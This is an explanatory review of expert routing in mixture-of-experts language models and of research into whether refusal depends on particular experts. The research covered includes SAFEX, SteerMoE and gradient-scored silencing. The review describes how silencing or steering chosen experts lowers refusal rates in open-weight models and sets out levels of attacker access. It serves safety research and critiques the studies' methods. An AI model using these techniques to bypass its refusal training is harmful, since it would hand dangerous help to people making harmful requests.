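# Expert routing and safety in mixture-of-experts language models: weak points, defences and monitoring

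## How mixture-of-experts models route text, and how refusal is measured

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that generates text using only a small part of itself for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, without a matching rise in computation. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) report in *Mixtral of Experts* that Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token.

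Developers train most such models to refuse harmful requests. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token passes through all the parameters, so whatever produces the refusal is always in use. In an MoE model, a request reaches only some of the experts, so refusal might depend on particular experts and might fail when text is routed to others. An operator could perhaps also use the record of the router's choices to detect harmful requests with little extra computation.

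### One token through one layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward network with a set of E smaller networks, called experts. All tokens still use the same attention part.

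The layer receives a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context (2,048 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B). Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, write the routing as follows:

1. The router multiplies h by a learned matrix W, which has one row per expert. The result, z = Wh, is a list of raw scores, the router logits.
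2. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities (top-k routing) and skips the rest.
4. It divides each surviving probability by the sum of the survivors, so that the weights again add up to 1.
5. Each chosen expert processes h, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and a token whose hidden state is just two numbers, h = (1, 2).

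| Expert | Row of W | Logit | Softmax probability | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | 0 |

The router selects experts 3 and 1. Their probabilities sum to 0.881, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 3 returns (0.5, −1) and expert 1 returns (2, 1), the layer's output is 0.731 × (0.5, −1) + 0.269 × (2, 1), or about (0.90, −0.46). The model adds this output to the token's running representation and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

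Models differ slightly in these steps. Mixtral applies the softmax after the selection, to the top logits only, which gives the same weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss does the same, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its router also adds a learned offset to each score, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026). OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, skips step 4 in the definition that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues give in *OLMoE* (2024). Its weights in the example would stay at 0.644 and 0.237, and the output would be a little smaller.

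Only the top two experts contribute to the layer's output, so expert 4, with a probability of 0.087, contributed nothing. If someone pushed expert 3's logit below all the others, the layer would use experts 1 and 4, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Removing an expert by lowering its score therefore brings in a substitute, which may have learned something quite different.

### The models and their expert counts

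Five models recur in the safety studies. The layer and expert counts come from the papers above and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), except for the gpt-oss layer counts, which come from *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026), as do the gpt-oss active parameters. The fourth column is the number of experts multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Experts used per token, per layer | Layers | Experts in the whole model | Parameters used per token |
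|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 32 | 256 | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 48 | 6,144 | 3 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 24 | 768 | 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 36 | 4,608 | 5.1 billion |

A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. In each layer, Mixtral's router chooses from 28 possible pairs of experts, while OLMoE's chooses from more than 4.4 billion sets of eight. Muennighoff and colleagues found that many small experts beat a few large ones for the same compute, but with diminishing gains. Going from 8 experts to 32 improved scores on two benchmarks by around 10%, and going from 32 to 64 added only 1–2%.

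Newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, keep this design and often use more, smaller experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. Its larger relative, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, and 10 experts according to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B uses 8 of 128 experts, plus one that is always on, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

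### Shared experts and load balancing

That always-on component is a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choices. It is meant to learn common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts can learn narrower things. Developers disagree about whether it helps. Muennighoff and colleagues compared using 4 of 32 routed experts with using 3 of 31 plus a shared expert, and the shared version did slightly worse. They attributed this to lost flexibility, since the change cut the possible combinations of experts per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. Alibaba dropped shared experts in Qwen3 but later brought them back. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one alongside its 256 routed experts, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Shared experts could matter for safety because no routing decision can make a token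 bypass them. None of the five models in the table has one, so findings about those models need to be tested again on models with shared experts.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, improves, and is then chosen more often. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any correction, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. It later sent some tokens to a second expert, while the others stayed nearly unused.

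The usual correction is to add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven routing, to the main prediction loss. For a batch of text, this penalty equals E × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, an even spread gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives 4. OLMoE's developers multiplied the penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the main loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced an alternative that drops the penalty. *Function Over Form* (2026) summarises this method as keeping a bias term for each expert and adjusting it according to how far the expert's load is from an even share.

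The penalty works against specialisation, and how much depends on how it is calculated. Large training runs split each batch of text among many processors, so a single processor may hold only a few documents, often all from one domain. If each processor computes the penalty on its own share, the penalty pushes the router to use all experts equally even when that share is entirely computer code. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pooled the counts across processors instead. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.1 to 54.3. Experts also separated more by topic. Under local balancing no expert took more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens, while under pooled balancing many took over 20% of the mathematics tokens. A further run counted as few tokens as the local version but drew them at random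 from the whole batch. It did about as well as full pooling, so the gain comes from the variety of the text rather than the larger sample.

### What experts specialise in

Experts develop their roles during training because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, while the router learns to send tokens to the experts that lower the error. Nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry. The routing also settles early. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, up to about 60% of the router's choices already matched its final ones.

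The two best-known early analyses disagree about what roles the experts have. Jiang and colleagues counted which Mixtral experts handled different kinds of document in the first, middle and last layers. Scientific papers from arXiv (written in the typesetting language LaTeX), biology abstracts and philosophy papers produced nearly the same distribution, and only a synthetic mathematics set differed slightly. Routing followed syntax more clearly, with the indentation of program code always going to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found strong topic preferences in OLMoE, where one expert in the first layer received almost all tokens from arXiv papers. Some experts also preferred particular vocabulary, such as one for religious words and another for place names. In the later layers, routing depended more on the word the model was about to produce than on the word it had just read.

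Muennighoff and colleagues also ran their own topic test on Mixtral and found close to uniform usage, so a difference in method does not explain the conflict. They suspect that Mistral built Mixtral by copying a finished dense model into each expert slot, which would give all experts the same starting point. Qiu and colleagues suggest that local load balancing caused the near-uniform usage. Neither group retrained Mixtral, so both explanations remain conjectures. Both imply that specialisation depends on how developers train a model, so a result about one model's experts is weak evidence about another's.

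*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that routing depends mainly on the token's identity, regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) dispute this in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. When they placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in program code, the two uses shared most experts in gpt-oss-20b's first layer but fewer in later layers. Their main argument is that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar logits, and any specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states. However, tokens with very different hidden states can still reach the same experts. The routing patterns are also hard to interpret, because prompts with different meanings could activate nearly identical experts during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt before writing, and activate different ones only once the model began to answer.

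Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, emphasise how much routing overlaps between topics. In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer took up to 70.5% of the routing weight across nine subject areas. The DeepSeek model had such a committee even though it already has two shared experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, and a second model could use most of these labels to predict accurately which texts would activate the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

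These findings are easier to reconcile at the level of individual neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each adds to the layer's output, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of those neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. A domain's neurons cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contain neurons that serve other domains.

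This complicates any search for safety-critical experts, the ones that a study links to refusal or to recognising harm. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in vocabulary, phrasing and subject, which also affect routing, so a difference in expert use between them may have nothing to do with safety. Silencing an expert (preventing it from contributing while the model runs) will probably also remove functions other than the intended one.

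### How refusal is trained, and where gaps could arise

A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency afterwards, typically in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference tuning, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely. Mistral used both steps for the instruction-following version of Mixtral, and the Allen Institute did the same for OLMoE. XSTest is a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones that merely sound unsafe. OLMoE's score on it rose from 59.7 to 84.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 82.6 after preference tuning.

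Sparse routing limits which experts each refusal example can change. During training, the correction from each token reaches only the experts that handled it, because the others have a weight of zero. Training could also reroute harmful requests, but training after pretraining seems to change routing very little. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the distribution of tokens over OLMoE's experts was about the same before and after both tuning steps. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive points in training. The rankings at neighbouring checkpoints correlated at 0.84–0.94 during pretraining and at more than 0.99 afterwards. Neither measurement isolates refusal, and individual tokens can switch experts without changing the overall distribution. Still, the results suggest that refusal training mostly adjusts experts along routes set during pretraining.

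Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that safety training covers the usual routes but neglects the alternatives, so a model may answer a harmful request that is forced onto an unusual route. *SAFEX* (2025) claims that refusal depends on a small subset of experts. This mechanism is plausible, but the size of the gap is unknown. Attention, shared experts and the other common parts of the model process every token, and refusal training can change all of them. Varied training examples also reach many routed experts, since hundreds process a single token. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a model's refusal depends on the routed experts.

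### What the safety measures count

Such experiments report a few rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests, usually harmful ones, that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer according to a stated test. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Evaluations of a defence should report the false-refusal rate alongside the others, because a useless model that refuses every request would still have a perfect refusal rate.

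Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack can greatly overstate the attack success rate, because some of those outputs would not help a wrongdoer. Suppose researchers silence some experts and send the altered model 100 harmful requests, and it refuses 60, a refusal rate of 60%. Of the other 40 outputs, 15 are garbled, 10 drift into harmless generalities and 15 offer real help. A scorer who counts every non-refusal as a success will report an attack success rate of 40%, while one who counts only the answers that would help a wrongdoer will report 15%.

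Removing parts of a model can garble its output. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the standing committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and gave the model multiple-choice questions. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, while the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. They did not systematically compare this with silencing other experts, so the result cannot show that the committee is special, but it does show that suppressing experts can leave a model unable to give any answer to some questions. A model in that state will also refuse less often, because it no longer writes coherent refusals. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore evidence that something in the model changed, but not enough to show that the model became dangerous. To show that, a person or a reliable automatic judge has to read the answers, and the model has to be tested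 on harmless tasks to check that it still performs normally.

### Three levels of attacker access

How worrying an attack is depends on what the attacker must already control.

An attacker with prompt-only access can send text and read the replies, as an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls malicious users of this kind "prompt-level adversaries", who control their own prompts but have no access to the model's parameters or the provider's machines. They can influence routing only indirectly, because changing the words in a prompt changes the hidden states and therefore the router's logits.

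An attacker who controls the running model can change its computation without changing the stored weights. Expert steering, which Fayyaz and colleagues use, does this by altering router scores so that the model uses chosen experts more or less often. This kind of attack requires running the model on one's own hardware or breaking into the system of someone who does.

An attacker who controls the weights can change the model permanently. They can fine-tune it until it stops refusing, edit particular experts, or plant a hidden trigger and pass the altered copy to others, who may deploy it without knowing it was tampered with.

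Researchers often group the second and third levels as white-box access, the ability to inspect or alter a model's weights and internal computation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both. That person has several ways to attack the model, so the practical importance of silencing experts depends on whether it takes fewer resources or damages the model less than ordinary fine-tuning. For a hosted service, it depends on whether text alone can produce the same effect. An attacker may also combine levels by studying a downloaded copy in detail and then sending only text to a hosted version of the same model. Such an attack is prompt-only when delivered but requires white-box access to prepare.

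## Counting which experts are used on harmful and harmless prompts

Anyone who wants to silence, protect or monitor particular experts first has to find them. The simplest method is to run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record which experts the routers select, and look for experts whose counts differ. This takes little more compute than running the model. Showing that the experts it finds have anything to do with refusal is much harder.

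### How SAFEX selects its experts

A team at Shenzhen University and ByteDance developed *SAFEX*, which assigns safety roles to experts by comparing how often each is used on three groups of prompts. The plain harmful group contains requests from public safety benchmarks, sampled evenly across categories such as fraud and illegal activities. The jailbreak group contains the same requests, rewritten to get past the model's refusal, for instance by paraphrasing them or placing them in a different context. The harmless group comes from two public moderation datasets.

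For each group, the team calculates how often each expert is active:

p(e | X) = (tokens in sample X that expert e processed) / (all tokens in sample X)

If a router spread tokens evenly, this frequency would be 25% for every expert in Mixtral (2 of 8) and 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128). To select experts, the team counts tokens in the model's reply.

A single count depends on which prompts are sampled. The team therefore draws several samples from each group, ranks the experts in each, and keeps only those in the top N in every sample. Suppose the top four experts in three samples of plain harmful prompts are {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, F} and {A, B, C, D}. The stable set is {A, B, D}, because C is missing from the second sample and F from the other two.

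Two set operations then assign the roles:

- Identification experts = stable set for plain harmful prompts ∩ stable set for jailbreak prompts
- Control experts = stable set for plain harmful prompts − stable set for jailbreak prompts

If the stable set for jailbreaks is {A, E, F}, then A is an identification expert, while B and D are control experts. Both groups of prompts contain harmful content, so the experts in both stable sets should recognise it. The model refuses plain requests far more often than jailbreaks, so the experts that are stable only for plain requests should produce the refusals.

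### The probe and silencing tests

To test the identification experts, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values. Each probe used one expert's output, averaged over the prompt's tokens, to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. In Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, probes on the identification experts were more accurate than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. They also caught more harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms.

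The outputs of these experts therefore carry information that separates the two collections of prompts. However, that information could be only topic or vocabulary, and the probe's success does not show that the model uses it to refuse. The comparison may also favour the identification experts because they are, by construction, among the most active in the model, while a random neighbour may process few of a prompt's tokens and so give its probe little data.

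The team set the control experts' router logits to minus infinity, so that the router could never choose them, and measured how often the model refused plain harmful requests. The last column gives the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts with no experts disabled.

| Model | Experts silenced | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
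| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

In the main result, disabling 12 experts in Qwen3 lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, but the altered model still refused more than 70% of requests. The 12 experts are 0.2% of the total, but that figure understates their share of the computation because the method picks experts that the router chooses often. If every token passed through all 12, they would fill 12 of the 384 expert slots that each token has in Qwen3, or about 3%.

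The slides for *SAFEX* present this as a test of whether the experts "causally enforce safety alignment". Silencing them made the model refuse less, but the team reports no run in which it silenced equally busy experts chosen at random, so removing any dozen busy experts might have the same effect. The closest thing to such a control is a run on Qwen3 that picked 15 experts without the repeated sampling. Silencing those experts lowered the refusal rate by only 7 percentage points, from 93.6% to 86.6%, so the choice of experts seems to matter a good deal. The test also measures only refusals, so the model may have replaced some of them with evasive or garbled text rather than harmful help.

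The team also concludes that MoE models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Its figures support this clearly only for Qwen3, where jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points in the MoE model and 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. The drops were 35.4 and 33.2 points for the Qwen1.5 models, and 23.8 and 21.4 points for Mixtral and the dense Mistral-7B. The dense Qwen models also use roughly ten times as many parameters per token as the MoE ones, so the Qwen comparisons don't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

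The published version of *SAFEX* adds a fine-tuning test, in which weight changes aimed at the control experts improved refusal of adversarial prompts.

### Whether the set difference isolates refusal

Rewriting a request as a jailbreak changes the chance of a refusal, but it can also make the prompt longer, wrap it in a story or give it an unusual format, which can all affect routing. An expert that mostly handles short, direct questions would be used often on the plain requests but be missing from the jailbreak list, so the procedure would classify it as a control expert.

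The results on harmless prompts suggest that this happens. The team reports that routing on harmless prompts resembles routing on plain harmful ones, and that jailbreaks shift it. In the charts for Mixtral, six of the ten experts shown for plain harmful requests are also among the ten shown for harmless requests, but only two are among the ten shown for jailbreaks. The overlap with harmless requests is smaller in the other two models charted. Yet the definition of a control expert does not use the harmless group. If expert B in the example above is also in the stable set for harmless prompts, it is probably used for ordinary requests of any kind, which leaves D as the only plausible candidate.

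Counting tokens in the reply creates a further problem. Qwen3 refused 93.6% of the plain requests and 45.2% of the jailbreaks, so the comparison is largely between refusals and a mixture of refusals and answers. An expert that helps to write stock apologies would look like a control expert even if the decision to refuse came from somewhere else, such as the attention layers. Silencing that expert could still reduce refusals by disrupting how the model words them. Comparing refused and answered requests of the same form would remove the effect of jailbreak formatting, but removing the effect of refusal wording would require counting only the tokens in the prompt.

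### Frequency and gradient scores in Mixtral

A smaller study, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), reached a different conclusion about how concentrated safety is among experts. This course project at the University of Hawai'i compared ten harmless and ten harmful prompts using two scores for each of Mixtral's 256 experts.

The frequency score is the expert's share of the router's choices in its layer. The gradient score measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the router's weights for that expert. If L is the model's average error in predicting each next token of the prompt, and expert e's row of the router matrix W holds d numbers, then its gradient score is

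G(e) = (1/d) Σᵢ |∂L/∂Wₑᵢ|

A high gradient score means that a small change to the expert's row would noticeably change how well the model predicts the prompt. The two scores are related because Mixtral calculates its weights only from the two selected logits, so an expert gets no gradient from tokens that aren't routed to it. But a frequently used expert can still have a low gradient score if giving it slightly more or less weight would barely affect the predictions.

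Both scores differed only slightly between the harmless and harmful groups. On an average harmless prompt, the 151 most-used experts accounted for 80% of the total frequency score, compared with 154 on a harmful prompt. The gradient score was much more concentrated, with 52 experts accounting for 80% of the total on a harmless prompt and 58 on a harmful one. Averaged over each group, the five most-used experts received 3.8% of all routing on harmless prompts and 4.0% on harmful ones.

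Siddiky called an expert shared if the gap between its group averages was below a threshold. By frequency, 216 of the 256 experts were shared, 22 leaned towards harmless prompts and 18 towards harmful ones. By gradient, 245 were shared, 6 leaned towards harmless prompts and 5 towards harmful ones. Siddiky set the thresholds after looking at the scores, so these counts describe the data at the chosen cut-offs and are not the results of a statistical test.

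To compare layers, Siddiky used the effective number of experts, e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the layer's routing shares. A layer that uses four experts equally has an effective number of 4, and one that sends 97% of its tokens to one expert and 1% to each of three others has about 1.2. Mixtral's maximum is 8. When measured by frequency, the average was 6.74 for harmless prompts and 6.87 for harmful ones, and the most selective layers were in the middle of the network (layers 8 to 15). But when measured by gradient, the most selective layers were the last ones, and the final layer had effective numbers of 2.89 and 3.22. Each group had only ten prompts, so gaps this small between harmful and harmless could easily come from the prompts' particular subjects.

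Siddiky then silenced five experts at a time and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. "Restricted" responses are refusals and other replies that give no meaningful help.

| | Experts chosen by frequency | Experts chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted responses before | 24 | 34 |
| Restricted responses after | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from restricted to helpful | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from helpful to restricted | 8 | 3 |

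Garbled replies would count as restricted here, so broken output cannot explain the falls. But the two baselines, which come from separate runs of the same unaltered model, differ by ten prompts, as much as the whole effect in the first column. An exact test, which assumes that changes in either direction are equally likely if silencing has no effect, gives p = 0.08 for the frequency set and p = 0.008 for the gradient set, so only the second result is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment also lacked a comparison with randomly chosen experts.

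The silenced experts were also those whose use was most skewed towards harmless prompts. Silencing them weakened refusal of harmful prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on the experts used most on harmful text.

Siddiky concludes that safety in Mixtral is subtle and distributed rather than handled by a small fixed set of experts. The reasons are that most experts process both harmful and harmless prompts, that the two scores highlight different layers, and that silencing five experts changed some responses without making refusal collapse. The conclusion may be right, but the first reason is weak. An expert used equally often on harmful and harmless prompts could still be essential to refusal, because its output depends on the hidden state it receives, and the counts don't measure that output. The silencing result is also ambiguous, since a better-chosen set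 of five might have had a larger effect.

### A larger test of frequency as a guide

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), from the same university, addressed several of these weaknesses in a follow-up, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*. They scored the experts of five models on 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts, then ranked the experts by how much higher their scores were on the harmful ones. They silenced the top-ranked experts and labelled the responses to 100 new harmful prompts by hand. They also silenced randomly chosen experts, ten times for each setting.

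Routing again differed little between harmful and harmless prompts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was between 0.007 and 0.041. Four to seven of the ten experts used most on harmless prompts were also among the ten used most on harmful ones, depending on the model.

Silencing experts chosen by gradient reduced refusals more than silencing the same number chosen by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average for randomly chosen experts in all 25. In OLMoE, silencing 21 gradient-chosen experts cut refusals from 34 to 9 per 100 prompts, and none of the replies was garbled. Silencing experts chosen by frequency or at random made OLMoE refuse more often at every setting. The gradient-chosen experts were deeper in the network, so the researchers repeated the test with frequency-chosen experts from the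 same layers. Silencing the gradient-chosen experts still reduced refusals more in 23 comparisons and tied in two. The gradient score measures only how well the model predicts the prompt, so it contains no information about refusal, and the researchers do not explain why it works better.

These results seem to conflict with the large effects in *SAFEX*. Silencing the ten experts chosen by frequency of use in Qwen3-30B-A3B removed 4 of the model's 94 refusals (4%), whereas silencing the 12 experts chosen in *SAFEX* removed 23.5%. The selection methods differ in two ways that might matter. Siddiky and colleagues counted experts while the model read the prompt and compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while *SAFEX* counted them during the reply and compared plain requests with jailbreaks. Both results could be correct if the *SAFEX* experts mainly help to write refusals, but nobody has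 compared the two methods directly.

Refusal rates also depend on the test prompts and the rules for judging replies. Unaltered Mixtral refused 70.8% of harmful requests in *SAFEX*, 24% and 34% in Siddiky's first study, and 58% in the follow-up, so a 20-point drop means something different at each starting rate.

### Few large experts or many small ones

Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, each large. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suggest that such experts have to serve many purposes, which would leave less room for a specialised safety expert. They recorded routing over the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, calculated how much each expert's frequency of use differed between the two groups, and took the entropy of those differences. Low entropy means that a few experts account for most of the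 difference.

| Model | Experts per layer | Parameters per expert | Entropy, counting only the top expert | Entropy, counting all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 176 million | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 24.9 million | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 6.3 million | 1.66 | 2.80 |

Mixtral's differences are the most spread out, even though it has the fewest experts. However, much of the gap depends on how experts are counted. Counting only the top expert for each token makes gpt-oss and OLMoE look highly concentrated, but counting every expert the router chose raises their entropy considerably. With every chosen expert counted, OLMoE had the same entropy as Mixtral, 3.15, under one of two safety-related system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message).

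Counting only the top expert is hard to justify for gpt-oss, because the router gives its four chosen experts nearly equal weight. The first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together the four receive 15% of the router's probability on average, barely more than the 12.5% they would get if it were spread evenly over all 32 experts.

Siddiky and colleagues also found that Mixtral spread its routing broadly. On harmful prompts, the effective number of experts was 89% of the maximum in Mixtral, 75% in Qwen1.5-MoE, 61% in OLMoE, 59% in DeepSeek-MoE and 34% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of this difference would appear even if routing were random. A 20-token prompt produces only 160 choices among the 128 experts in each Qwen3 layer, so random routing would use them unevenly. It would give about 64% in Qwen3 and 93% in Mixtral. Qwen3's measured 34% is well below 64%, so its routing is selective,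 but the raw percentages exaggerate how much it differs from Mixtral.

The evidence is consistent with the idea that models with a few large experts concentrate their routing less, but does not establish it. Mixtral is the only model with few experts in either comparison, and the way Mistral trained it may also explain its broad routing. Expert size also does not predict the order of the other two models in the entropy table, since OLMoE has smaller and more numerous experts than gpt-oss but higher entropy.

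Broad routing also does not clearly protect a model against the silencing of experts. In *SAFEX*, silencing two experts in Mixtral reduced refusals almost as much as silencing twelve in Qwen3. In the gradient tests, Mixtral lost at most 15.5% of its refusals, less than OLMoE (73.5%), DeepSeek-MoE (28.1%) and Qwen3 (21.3%) but more than Qwen1.5-MoE (12.8%). Siddiky and colleagues found that the loss tended to be larger in models whose routing was more concentrated on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.90, but with five models this could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

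### What a difference in counts can mean

The 500 harmful prompts in the follow-up study all came from one dataset, AdvBench, and the 500 harmless ones from another, AEGIS 2.0. If differences in subject, length or style between the datasets affect routing, they will appear as a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Adding more prompts from the same datasets would make the difference in counts more certain but no easier to interpret.

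Topic alone can produce a large gap. For example, suppose an expert handles 40% of tokens in texts about chemistry and 5% of all other tokens, whether or not the request is harmful. If half of the harmful tokens are about chemistry, the expert processes 22.5% of them (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%). If a tenth of the harmless tokens are about chemistry, it processes 8.5% of those. The 14-point gap would put this expert high on a list of safety-critical experts, although harmfulness has no effect on how often it is used within either topic group.

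*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each expert's count on harmless prompts from its count on harmful ones. This removes experts that are used heavily on all text, but it would leave the chemistry expert in place. So would the difference in activation rates that Fayyaz and colleagues use to choose experts for steering. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that routing follows the topic of a request much more than its intent.

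The way researchers combine counts can also change which layers seem to matter for safety. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranked OLMoE's experts under three kinds of jailbreak. When it ranked them separately for each batch of prompts, the selected experts clustered in the earliest layers. Ranking them by scores averaged over all batches instead spread the top 128 almost evenly, with 4 to 12 in each layer, where an even split would give 8. The paper's proposed explanation is that experts in early layers react strongly but differently to different prompts, so their scores cancel out in the average, while later experts show a weaker but steadier difference.

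Counts can show that a model uses its experts at different rates on two sets of prompts. If the difference holds on new prompts from other sources, it may be enough for a detector, which needs only a reliable association. Counts cannot show that an expert causes refusal, because an expert may be used often when the model refuses without contributing to the refusal. To establish cause, researchers have to change the routing and compare the effect with that of changing other experts that are used about as often. Counts also cannot separate intent from topic unless each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on the same subject and in similar words.

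## Switching experts off or forcing them on

Changing how much a model uses an expert and checking whether it still refuses gives stronger evidence than counting how often the model uses that expert, because the prompts stay the same. If a model refuses a request but answers the identical request after someone switches off a few experts, differences in topic, length or phrasing can't explain the change.

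However, silencing an expert also removes its other functions and puts another expert in its place, so refusals may fall only because this disturbs the model in general. Fayyaz and colleagues also point out that a model can often use similar experts instead, so an expert may have been contributing even if silencing it changes nothing.

A convincing experiment therefore needs three further measurements. The first is the effect of silencing the same number of randomly chosen experts, ideally ones the router uses about as often. Suppose refusals fall from 90% to 60% when researchers silence the experts they selected, and from 90% to 80% when they silence random ones. Then 20 of the 30 points depend on the selection, and the other 10 would follow from any disturbance of that size. The second is a fluency test, which shows whether the model can still write proper sentences. The third is a test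 of general ability, such as a set of exam questions, which shows whether a model that still writes well has become worse at recalling facts or reasoning.

### How SteerMoE finds experts

Fayyaz and colleagues presented SteerMoE, a method for steering experts, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. To find experts linked to safety, they used BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers in which people labelled the harmful answers. They paired each question with its harmful answer from the dataset and, separately, with a refusal taken from a list of 12 stock sentences. They ran both versions through the model and recorded which experts its routers selected for the tokens of each answer.

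They scored every expert by its risk difference, the gap between two activation rates:

Δ = (refusal tokens that the expert processed / all refusal tokens) − (compliance tokens that it processed / all compliance tokens)

An expert active on 300 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 100 of 1,000 compliance tokens scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A positive score links the expert to safe answers and a negative score links it to unsafe ones. The researchers preferred this risk difference to a ratio because ratios become unstable when counts are low. For example, an expert active on 5 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 1 of 1,000 compliance tokens has a ratio of 5, compared with 3 for the first expert, but it scores only 0.004.

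Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so the topic of the request cannot produce the gap, as it could if harmful prompts were compared with unrelated harmless ones. The answers still differ in length, vocabulary and content.

### Steering towards safety

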